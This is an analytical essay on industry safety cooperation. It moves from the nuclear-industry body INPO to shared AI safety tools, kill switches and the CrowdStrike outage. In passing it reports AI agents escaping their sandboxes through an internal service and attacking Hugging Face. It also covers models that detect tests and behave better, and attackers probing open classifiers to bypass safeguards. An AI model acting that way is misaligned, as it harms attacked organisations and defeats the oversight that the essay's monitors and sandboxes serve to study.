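The oil-spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate's letter attributes it to six engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to the company's managers, got nowhere and went to the NRC. INPO had known for years that the plant was badly run, but it had recently raised the plant's grade, and it learned how widespread the sleeping was only after the shutdown. Inspections that managers expect can easily miss what happens on a night shift.

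INPO had more influence over what happened next. A panel of industry experts criticised the company's recovery plan for blaming the operators and sparing head office. In September, the NRC's chairman rebuked the executives. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) quotes his spokesman as calling it the strongest tongue-lashing he had heard the chairman give. INPO rated the plant 5 again that month. When its inspectors presented their findings in October, the chief executive asked why they were telling him about problems when the company had just reorganised. Pate then went over his head by asking the company to give the letter to its directors, its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

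Peer pressure therefore failed while the plant was running and making money, but worked once the regulator had closed the plant and the board needed INPO's support to reopen it. Rees also concluded that INPO's authority depended partly on the NRC's backing.

### Did INPO make plants safer?

American reactors have become much more reliable since 1979. According to the US Energy Information Administration, they produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 58 per cent in 1985, 66 per cent in 1990, 88 per cent in 2000 and 91 per cent in 2010. The oil-spill commission also reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents compared with the 1980s. The country has had no comparable reactor accident since Three Mile Island.

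It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused, because every utility joined and there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also required better training, instruments and emergency procedures after the accident. The closest to a direct estimate is a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects on American plants. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the study linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The results of such a model depend on what its builders assume would have happened without INPO.

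The timing of the gains suggests that other causes mattered, since output hardly rose in INPO's first five years and rose fastest in the 1990s. Operators were learning to refuel less often and more quickly, which raises output whether or not it improves safety. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half the country's reactors to companies that competed to sell power. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that these sales and the accompanying mergers raised the reactors' operating performance by about 10 per cent.

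The closing of weak plants probably explains less of the rise. Suppose that ten of the 112 reactors running in 1990 produced only 40 per cent of their possible output, and that all ten closed. If every reactor were the same size, the average would rise from 66 to about 68.5 per cent. The actual average rose by 22 percentage points over the decade, so the surviving plants must have improved a great deal.

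Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety. A plant that rarely breaks down puts less strain on its emergency systems, but a company can keep its output high by postponing repairs. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten deep into the reactor's steel lid. The owner had put production ahead of safety and ignored several signs of corrosion, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group summarising a report by Congress's auditors. INPO had been inspecting American plants for two decades by then, but both it and the NRC had missed the problem.

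INPO's success can also weaken the regulator it depends on. The NRC carried out ten special inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. In 2026 the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive" than the NRC's own. Nieh has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections. The head of the industry's lobby group expects routine inspections to fall by 40 per cent, according to POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026). If INPO works partly because its members fear the NRC, fewer NRC inspections could reduce the protection that both provide.

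### Secrecy and the public

INPO keeps its grades and inspection reports confidential. Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project, a watchdog group, compared some of these reports with the NRC's public ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the INPO reports described a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed. Walsh, co-chair of a citizens' group that wanted to close a plant in New York state, complained to officials that an industry group had become the watchdog and removed the public scrutiny that the law guaranteed.

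GAO confirmed part of the complaint. The NRC was issuing about 90 public safety notices a year, but in about 12 cases over two years it had dropped a notice because INPO had already warned the plants privately. As a result, people living near the plants might not have known about dangers that the operators knew about. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already issued a warning.

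INPO replied that staff would be less open with inspectors if the reports were public. It also argued that companies would become defensive and aim only to meet the legal minimum. Its reports compare plants with a standard well above that minimum, so a list of shortcomings might make an adequate plant look dangerous. A federal court ruled in 1990 that the NRC could keep INPO's event reports confidential, and an appeals court agreed in 1992.

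The argument that confidentiality encourages frankness is plausible, but nobody has tested it by publishing INPO's evaluations. Confidentiality did not make Philadelphia Electric's managers frank. The secrecy was also never complete. Plants must report significant events to the NRC, which publishes those reports, and since 1990 the NRC's inspectors at each plant have had to read INPO's evaluations, though they may not keep copies. The public can therefore learn that a pump failed, while INPO's grade and its criticism of the managers stay private. AI developers could likewise publish reports of incidents and keep their assessments of the causes private.

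### Which conditions AI developers meet

AI developers share some of the utilities' reasons to cooperate. A utility that lost public trust could damage trust in the others, and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face added urgency to an investigation that also covers its competitors. But a developer that loses trust may also lose customers to a rival. Most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they had little business to lose by helping another plant.

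Competition does not necessarily prevent this kind of cooperation, because INPO survived the sale of reactors to companies that did compete. But those companies all sold the same product, and sharing a better maintenance routine revealed little that could help a rival win customers. An engineer visiting a frontier AI developer, by contrast, might learn how to train a better model. The oil-spill commission said INPO's methods would be hard to copy in offshore drilling, where technology also varies more, partly because companies feared exposing confidential information. The Oil & Gas Journal added that antitrust law worries oil companies more than regulated utilities. Confidentiality and antitrust law are problems for AI developers too.

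Removing names from reports would also protect AI developers less than it protects nuclear operators. A reader could not easily guess which of 66 nuclear sites had a faulty pump, but engineers at five rival developers could probably tell whose agents had escaped. Using independent inspectors, such as METR's, instead of rivals' staff would reduce the risk of leaks, but developers would learn less from one another.

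American reactors use a few basic designs and last for decades, so a lesson about a valve can stay useful for years. AI models have much in common, but developers build different systems around them and replace the models every few months. An inspection every two years would miss several generations of models, so a planned AI standards body would need to inspect far more often.

Developers also lack a regulator like the NRC, which can withdraw a company's permission to operate. As an example of what can happen without one, the oil-spill commission described a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to see how exposed they were to falling house prices.

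Insurance might supply some of the missing pressure. In the earlier example, a rival given a kill switch for free would leave it off because running it cost $300 million a year and saved the rival only $200 million. An insurer could reverse that decision by charging the rival more than $100 million a year extra if it left the switch off. With five developers in all, the other four would together save $400 million a year if the rival used the switch, so they would have good reason to set up a mutual insurer that charged the extra premium. This would work only if the rival needed the insurance, and a very rich developer might prefer to bear its own losses unless the law, its lenders or its customers required cover.

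Recruiting newcomers is also difficult. Camacho found that in April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit to a system designed around large reactors. Another, Oklo, which OpenAI's Sam Altman supports, hoped to join that year. In July TerraPower, which is outside the programme, became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO as a full member. Established utilities still depend on the conduct of companies that stay out, and a new AI company with little reputation to protect could be just as hard to recruit.

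## Safety tools that AI developers have released to everyone

Several AI companies and one government institute have published safety tools that any competitor can download. Most of these tools test models or filter users' requests. The closest to a kill switch is a package that the chip designer Nvidia launched in September 2026, but Nvidia gives away only part of it.

### Tests for misbehaving models

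In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that tests models for tendencies such as deceiving users, flattering them or helping with harmful requests. The tester describes a situation in ordinary language, for example an office assistant that finds evidence of fraud. An AI model called the auditor plays the other people and systems in that situation and talks to the model under test. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it. Anthropic's first trial covered 14 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Testers need only the access that any paying customer has, so a developer can test a competitor's model without the competitor's help.

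Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, tests one behaviour in more depth. A researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom generates many situations that might bring it out, runs them and measures how often the behaviour appears. Anthropic has since built Bloom into Petri.

Petri, a tool for testing AI models, is available under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. However, models can often detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual. An add-on called Dish makes detection less likely by running the test with the model's real instructions and harness. A developer has both for its own models but usually keeps them private, so rivals who run Petri on those models get a less realistic test.

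Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation, so that the industry would see the results as neutral and credible. Competitors have reason to distrust a test that Anthropic controls and that also grades Anthropic's own models. SawStop faced a similar problem, which it never solved, when it asked competitors to accept a standard while it held the patents. The transfer does not remove every source of bias, because a Claude model acting as judge might overlook the same faults as the Claude model it is judging.

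Anthropic has used Petri on every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made Petri a major part of its checks on whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic does not name any rival developer that uses it.

The UK institute had published its own testing software, Inspect, in May 2024, also under the MIT licence. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a program that takes the model through them and a scorer that marks the results. If the model is an agent, Inspect can run its commands in a sandbox. The institute has also published many tests, but it keeps the most sensitive ones private, such as those for skills that could help someone make a biological weapon.

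Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published some of its tests for dangerous abilities in a form that runs on Inspect. This is better evidence that a frontier developer has adopted Inspect than any known for Petri. It probably helped that Inspect came from a government institute, because Google could use it without depending on a competitor.

### OpenAI's content filter

OpenAI's main contribution is a pair of classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as allowed and forbidden. It released gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on 29 October 2025. Both take a written policy as input along with the text, and output a classification and their reasoning. Most classifiers instead learn fixed rules from thousands of labelled examples, so a company that changes its rules has to collect new examples and retrain the classifier. With OpenAI's models, a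 gaming forum could start blocking posts that trade cheats by adding a paragraph to its policy.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), the models handle only text and are available under the Apache 2.0 licence and a separate usage policy. The Apache licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software. It also covers any of the contributor's patents that the software needs, and the contributor can revoke this permission only if the user sues over patents. OpenAI developed the release with ROOST, a non-profit that builds open tools for online safety. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls the models a shared resource that nobody can withdraw. The licence gives a competitor firmer protection than Volvo's informal promise did, although OpenAI could still stop improving the models.

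The test results were mixed. On OpenAI's own test, the larger model scored 46.3 per cent and GPT-5, a much bigger general model, scored 43.2 per cent, as McKay reported in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The scores look poor partly because the test applied several policies to each text and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47 per cent of the time.

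OpenAI also compared the models with Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which it based them. On ToxicChat, a public test of chatbot conversations, Safety Reasoner and GPT-5 both narrowly beat the released models, according to Analytics Vidhya's *What is gpt-oss-safeguard?* (2025). On another test, the released models scored slightly higher than Safety Reasoner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The released models therefore do not seem much weaker than OpenAI's own tool, at least for the kinds of content in these tests.

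A classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than the new models on complex risks. The new models are also slower and need more computing power, so OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. It has sometimes used up to 16 per cent of its total computing power for this kind of safety reasoning. The models' written reasoning can also misstate the policy they were supposed to apply, so people can't rely on it to check a model's decision.

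OpenAI withheld more of its policies than of its software. In March 2026 it published six policies for protecting teenagers, covering subjects such as dangerous challenges and violent role play. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) acknowledges that these six do not reflect all of its internal policies or safeguards. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that advised on the policies, said many developers had been starting from scratch. For those developers, a well-written policy may be as useful as the classifier.

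Early testers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard classifier included the chat service Discord and the safety company SafetyKit, according to TechInformed. The smaller model runs on a graphics chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have. Programmers can also use the models through Mozilla.ai's library of AI safeguards, according to its *gpt-oss-safeguard* documentation. Discord, SafetyKit and Mozilla.ai do not train frontier models. Google's role in founding ROOST does not mean that it uses OpenAI's classifier.

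### The nuclear-risk classifier

Anthropic was less open with a classifier, announced in August 2025, for spotting people who want help with nuclear weapons. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear warheads. Telling a would-be bomb maker from a student asking about reactors is hard, and much of the knowledge needed to do it is secret.

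The agency spent a year testing Claude and listed signs that a conversation might be dangerous. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Anthropic gave its overall accuracy as 96 per cent, which is consistent with those figures if about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful.

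Almost nobody who asks about nuclear physics wants to build a bomb, so false alarms matter more in ordinary use than they did in the test. If only about 75 of the test prompts were harmless, a classifier that wrongly flagged 4 per cent of harmless conversations would still have had roughly a one in 20 chance of flagging none of them. Anthropic was already using the classifier on real conversations and said early results were good, but it gave no figures.

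Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* promised to share the company's "approach" with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. It said this could be a blueprint for any developer that wanted to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Sharing the approach offers rivals much less than sharing the classifier would, because they would still need the agency's help, and a small company may struggle to get a year of it. Neither the classifier nor the list of signs appears to be public.

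No rival is known to have built a classifier from Anthropic's method, although Anthropic may have briefed the other members of the Frontier Model Forum privately. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) on nuclear security, published in January, covers a related problem, the protection of civilian nuclear materials and power plants. In its public summary, the Forum described uncertainty about which safeguards developers should build.

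### Nvidia's agent software and watchdog

Nvidia announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, citing recent cases of agents getting around their controls. The platform combines OpenShell, which is free software, with Sentry, a watchdog that runs on Nvidia hardware.

OpenShell puts each agent in its own sandbox. The agent starts with no permissions, and the operator gives it access only to the files and connections its task requires. When the agent tries to contact another system, a program outside its control, called the supervisor, checks the request against the operator's rules. The supervisor can let an agent read a customer database but stop it from changing anything. It also holds the real passwords and adds one to a request only after approving the request, so the agent never has the password.

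Nvidia's *OpenShell* page describes two other features that matter for stopping agents. The operator can control which AI models an agent contacts, which makes it harder for a harness to switch to a competitor's model. A checking program can also use formal logic to test whether a set of permissions stays within the operator's limits and, if not, give an example of an action that would break those limits.

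Sentry is closer to a kill switch. It runs on the BlueField-4, a separate chip that handles network traffic in a data centre. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes one Nvidia design in which the chip sits on the path between the agent and its model. If Sentry cuts that path, the agent stalls. Nvidia claims that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds of the agent trying to leave its sandbox, but has not published an independent test of this.

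Nvidia released its OpenShell sandbox under the Apache 2.0 licence, and programmers can adapt it to processors from other makers, including Intel. Sentry, the watchdog, needs hardware that supports it. Nvidia publishes a reference design that other manufacturers can build into products and sell, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia’s new platform looks to stop AI agents breaking out of control* (2026). A developer without BlueField-4 chips can therefore use OpenShell for free but has to buy the chips to run Sentry or build its own watchdog.

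Two competing frontier developers have agreed to work with the platform. Anthropic has connected its service for running Claude agents to OpenShell and BlueField, and SpaceXAI is using the platform for its Grok models and Cursor coding agents. Nvidia's announcement does not name OpenAI, Google or Meta as partners. Both announced uses involve agents that customers run, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test with some safeguards off. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceXAI said it would use the platform for such tests.

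Nvidia's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* recommends the company's strictest settings for these tests, with all communication blocked by default and misbehaving agents isolated automatically. But it acknowledges that such controls are "not infallible", because the operator's rules can be wrong. OpenAI's agents got out through an internal service that they could reach from their sandboxes. If an operator allowed a similar connection under OpenShell, the software would permit it until someone noticed the mistake.

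Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* reasonably calls Nvidia's platform a safety net, not a universal off switch. The platform can stop an agent only where someone has installed it, and Nvidia's customers can't use it to stop an agent that attacks them from somebody else's computers.

### PhotoDNA and vetted licences

Microsoft chose to share PhotoDNA with restrictions. The tool, which recognises known images of child abuse, was developed in 2009 by Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College. PhotoDNA turns a picture into a string of numbers, or fingerprint, that hardly changes if someone resizes the picture. A website can compare the fingerprint of each upload with a list of fingerprints from known abuse images. The website does not need to keep the original images, but PhotoDNA cannot recognise new abuse images.

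Microsoft donated PhotoDNA to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects reports of child sexual abuse images. It also licenses the tool free to companies and other organisations that apply and pass its checks. Facebook adopted it in 2011, and Twitter, Reddit, Discord and others followed. Since 2015 Microsoft has offered an online version for companies that do not want to install the program themselves. PhotoDNA has a longer public record of use by other technology companies than any of the AI tools, although its licence is stricter.

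The main reason for vetting is that someone with a copy of the program could alter an image repeatedly until it no longer matched. But secrecy also kept most outside researchers from checking Microsoft's claims, including that nobody could recreate a picture from its fingerprint. In 2021 Anish Athalye, a researcher at MIT, trained a model that produced rough likenesses of ordinary photographs from their PhotoDNA fingerprints, which companies had treated as safe to share. The same year, Neal Krawetz, a specialist in computer forensics, published a description of how PhotoDNA works, so the vetting had not kept the method secret.

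Facebook published a rival fingerprinting program, PDQ, in 2019 for anyone to use. It is hard to tell from experience with the two programs whether open release or vetting works better, because offenders who get an image past either one usually leave no record.

Vetting would suit the nuclear classifier better than Petri. The classifier draws on sensitive knowledge and few organisations need it, so checking applicants would be manageable. The NNSA or Anthropic could run it as an online service, as Microsoft does with PhotoDNA, so that a small developer could use it without seeing how it works. But the developer would then have to send its customers' conversations to a government agency or a competitor, and many customers would object. A licensed copy that ran on the developer's own computers would avoid this problem but would be easier to leak.

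### Help for attackers

OpenAI's classifiers drew the most detailed criticism. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, said in *OpenAI’s new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) that publishing them could help attackers as well as defenders. Someone with a copy can privately try huge numbers of prompts until one gets through. Attacks developed on an open model sometimes work on closed models too, so publication might weaken the defences of companies that never used the tool.

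Robert Trager, a co-author of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, replied that determined attackers succeed anyway. His group had found, by chance, a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95 per cent of the time. If that figure is typical, publishing a classifier can raise such an attacker's success rate by at most 5 percentage points, while a small company that previously had no filter can use the classifier to stop many less determined people. But publication could also make attacks easier, so that more people attempt them. Trager's argument would also weaken if private safeguards improved.

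Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, expected some harm in the short term but stronger defences later, because researchers can find faults and suggest fixes. This reasoning has a long history in computer security. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and modern encryption follows this principle.

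Kerckhoffs's principle applies much better to OpenShell than to a classifier. OpenShell keeps passwords and permissions out of the agent's reach, and the agent cannot get them just by knowing how the software works. If a researcher finds a flaw in the code, Nvidia can correct it for everyone who installs the update. A classifier has no separate key. Its weights determine what it blocks, anyone can study a published copy, and engineers cannot correct a mistake in the weights as precisely as they can correct a line of code. Publishing the design of a kill switch therefore seems safer than publishing the monitor that triggers it.

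Published tests have a different weakness, because a developer can train its model on them. The model may then score well in those situations without behaving better in others. Petri limits the problem by having the auditor improvise each conversation, and a tester can write situations that no developer has seen. The UK institute publishes the software but keeps some tests private, which offers similar protection.

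### False confidence

A free filter may give a company false confidence if nobody responds to its alarms. The nuclear classifier missed 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts in its test. If each attempt independently had that chance of getting through, someone who made ten would have a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic could suspend the account after the first few alarms. A company that used the same classifier without anyone to respond would get much less protection.

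OpenAI's release has similar limits. The company combines several kinds of safeguard and has staff who look for weaknesses, whereas a small business might rely on gpt-oss-safeguard alone. OpenAI warned that its teen policies were only a starting point and that developers should combine them with other measures, but some developers may not read or follow that advice.

Without these models, a small business would often have no filter at all. Mavroudis thought they would be useful to small companies that could not train their own, and even an imperfect filter is an improvement for a company that does not take greater risks because of it. The danger that companies will take greater risks is larger with Nvidia's platform, because Nvidia promotes it as a way to give agents longer and more important tasks. A bank that lets an agent control payments because Sentry is monitoring it might end up less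 safe than a bank with neither the agent nor Sentry. If most banks used Sentry, a single fault could also disable it at all of them at once.

### Commercial motives

Nolan also reported suspicions that OpenAI wanted to reduce Anthropic's advantage. Anthropic's reputation for strong safeguards had helped it win business customers, and OpenAI was giving those customers a similar kind of filter for free. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 32 per cent of business use of large language models in 2025 and OpenAI had 25 per cent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its exact figures should be treated with some caution.

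Nvidia has a more obvious commercial interest. Its free software runs especially well on its own processors and works alongside a watchdog that requires its network chips, so customers have more reason to buy both. The platform may also serve a political purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) describes it as reflecting chief executive Jensen Huang's view that AI safety requires better engineering, not government regulation. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which introduces a group of companies that develop open security tools, urges governments not to impose blanket restrictions on open models.

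That post's main example is the Hugging Face break-in. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed AI tools blocked its requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need tools they control. But GLM 5.2 is a general-purpose model, so the example supports open models more than open safety tools. Attackers can also use a model that helps defenders without verifying who they are.

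A commercial motive does not make a tool less useful, and it can help explain why a company would keep paying for it. In the earlier example, giving a kill switch to one rival left its owner $50 million worse off in the first year. If the gift also brought in $60 million in profit from chip sales, the owner would share the switch. But a company with this motive has most reason to give away what helps its own sales, as Nvidia did when it released the sandbox and kept the watchdog tied to its hardware.

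John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, warned that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, one company's idea of safety would become everyone's. That problem would remain even if OpenAI had no commercial motive. ROOST answers that users of gpt-oss-safeguard write their own policies. That is a good answer for a large company with lawyers and safety staff, but a small developer is more likely to copy the policies OpenAI has published. Because those policies are open, other groups can at least publish alternatives, and everyone.AI, a non-profit that advised OpenAI on them, has already written one about teenagers who become too dependent on a chatbot.

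## The CrowdStrike outage and the danger of relying on one tool

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to Falcon, a product the American company CrowdStrike sells for detecting and blocking hackers, crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines, hospitals and banks had to stop or delay much of their work. A safety tool had caused the harm, and it affected so many organisations at once because they all relied on it. Engineers call this a common failure, meaning one fault that disables every user of the same tool. AI developers would run the same risk if they all adopted one kill switch.

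### The missing value

Falcon runs a program called the sensor on customers' computers. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, it sent small files describing new hacking techniques to look for. CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages, because it wanted to respond quickly to new attacks.

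CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the software. In February 2024 the company added a feature that compared 21 values describing a computer's activity with patterns in these files, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The company's tests missed the mistake because they used a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st position, so the sensor never read the missing value. The first four updates that used the feature worked because they also had a wildcard there.

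The 19 July file had a real pattern in the 21st position. The sensor tried to read the missing 21st value, went past the end of its list into the wrong part of the computer's memory, and crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it also counted 21 values.

If an ordinary program crashes, Windows can close it and keep running. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor and block almost anything. A faulty program there can crash the whole computer, as Geller explained in Cybersecurity Dive.

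### Why repairs took ten days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Windows computers that were offline during that time were unaffected, as were all Mac and Linux computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The disruption was out of proportion to that share because many of CrowdStrike's customers ran critical services.

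Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the correction. Staff then had to repair each of these machines, often in person. Microsoft (2024) published a repair tool that staff could put on a USB stick, but they might also need a long recovery key for each computer with an encrypted disk. The outage prevented some organisations from getting those keys, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*.

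CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July. That is roughly normal, since the number varies by about 1 per cent from week to week. Meanwhile, criminals sent fake repair manuals and updates that contained malicious software.

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It now tests each new file more thoroughly and sends it to a small group of computers first, then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. It also hired two outside companies to review its code. By July 2025, the sensor could detect repeated crashes and automatically put the computer into a safe mode, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025).

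Customers can now delay the files too, though heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* notes that this has its own risks. A customer that waits a day to see whether an update is safe goes that day without protection against the newest attacks. CrowdStrike still runs part of Falcon in the kernel because attackers also operate there, and a new fault in that part could crash a whole computer.

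### One shared switch or five separate ones

A hypothetical example shows when a shared kill switch is safer than separate ones. Suppose five developers each have their own switch, which fails in 10 per cent of uses. The failures are independent, so one switch failing doesn't make another more likely to fail. The developers could instead all adopt a better design that fails in 2 per cent of uses, but when it fails, it fails for all five at once.

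If all five developers need their switches at once, the chance that every separate switch works is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one fails. The chance that all five fail is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000. With the shared design, both chances of failure are 2 per cent.

| Failures needed for a disaster | Chance with separate switches | Chance with the shared switch |
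|---|---|---|
| At least one | 41% | 2% |
| At least two | 8.1% | 2% |
| At least three | 0.86% | 2% |
| All five | 0.001% | 2% |

The shared switch is better for a weakest-link problem, where any one failure would be a disaster. For example, if an agent's harness can move between all five developers' models, all five kill switches must work to stop the agent.

Separate switches are better if a disaster requires all of them to fail. Suppose that agents running on all five developers' models are flooding a hospital's network with traffic, and the network can cope unless all five groups continue. A shared switch then makes a disaster 2,000 times as likely as separate switches would.

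Many accidents would fall between these extremes. If each failure cost $1 billion and the costs added up, the expected loss would be $500 million with separate switches and $100 million with the shared one. Separate switches would have the lower expected loss only if five simultaneous failures cost more than about $25 billion, five times the sum of the separate losses. That could happen if, for example, emergency services could handle one runaway system but not five.

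### Switches that only look independent

Separate switches can still fail together if they depend on the same thing. Suppose all five need one cloud service to confirm a shutdown order, and that service is down 1 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one switch fails rises only from 41 to 42 per cent, but the chance that all five fail rises from 1 in 100,000 to just over 1 in 100. A flaw in a chip that all five developers used would raise the risk in the same way. Anthropic and SpaceXAI already use Nvidia's agent platform, so their controls have at least one part in common.

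AI monitors that decide when to use a switch may also make the same mistakes, even if different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas picking at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When models marked the answers of weaker models, they tended to score them too highly because they counted shared mistakes as correct.

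Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since otherwise unrelated models could choose the same plausible wrong answer. The same caution applies more strongly to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper suggests similar training data, training methods and designs as likely reasons. But if three good forecasters each gave an event a 30 per cent chance and it happened, they would all be wrong by the same amount, even if they had no flaw in common.

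Using several copies of one model adds even less protection. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies predicted about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters. A standard formula gives this number, where n is the number of copies and r is the correlation between their errors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 count as 1.4 independent copies. Five copies of one monitor with the same correlation would count as about 1.3, so a developer would gain little by requiring three of the five to agree before stopping an agent.

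Developers can also share a weakness by using the same methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines seven ways of training or adjusting models to behave safely and seven conditions in which these might fail. The three methods that were cheap and fitted easily into current training shared almost all of their weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable method can be worth more than a better one if it fails in different conditions. Their comparison is based on argument rather than experiments and doesn't cover kill switches, but its conclusion about reliability is consistent with the example of the five developers.

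*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that if similar AI models write, defend and test a program, all three can miss the same flaw. Two rival developers could likewise end up with the same mistake in their shutdown software if they used the same AI model to write it.

### Mistaken shutdowns and intruders

The CrowdStrike outage was more like a kill switch going off by mistake than one failing to work. Falcon stopped computers that should have kept running, rather than letting hackers in.

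A mistaken shutdown could do similar damage now that many businesses depend on AI models. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned that a model's sudden disappearance could disrupt businesses overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security added that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models. Barlet advised businesses to have an alternative from another provider.

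That advice works much better if providers have separate switches. Suppose that a hospital can use models from either of two developers, and that each developer's own switch wrongly keeps its model offline 1 per cent of the time. If these errors are independent, the hospital has no model 0.01 per cent of the time. A shared switch with a fifth of that error rate, wrongly keeping both models offline 0.2 per cent of the time, would leave the hospital without a model 20 times as often as the separate switches.

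The faulty CrowdStrike file was an accident, but it showed how quickly a company's update system could disable millions of computers. An intruder who took over the control centre for a shared kill switch could deliberately shut down the systems of every developer connected to it. Government officials with the power to order shutdowns would also need a secure way to send the order.

Developers can reduce this danger by sharing the switch's design but not control over it. If each developer has its own keys, a thief who steals one set can shut down only one company's systems. Separate keys would not help if the shared design had a flaw that let intruders bypass them. A developer could also require two people to approve a shutdown, but finding the second person might delay it in an emergency.

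### Common rules for different switches

Microsoft responded to the outage by setting common rules for competing security companies without making them use the same product. In September 2024 it met with these companies and government officials to discuss how to prevent another outage. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) reports a consensus that customers benefit from a choice of security products. The companies also agreed that they should openly share how their products work, handle updates and deal with disruptions.

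Security companies in Microsoft's partner programme now have to release updates gradually, watch for problems and test their incident response plans, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). Microsoft sells its own security product, so it was setting rules for its rivals. David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, acknowledged the competition in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, but said it was in Microsoft's interest for the other companies to succeed.

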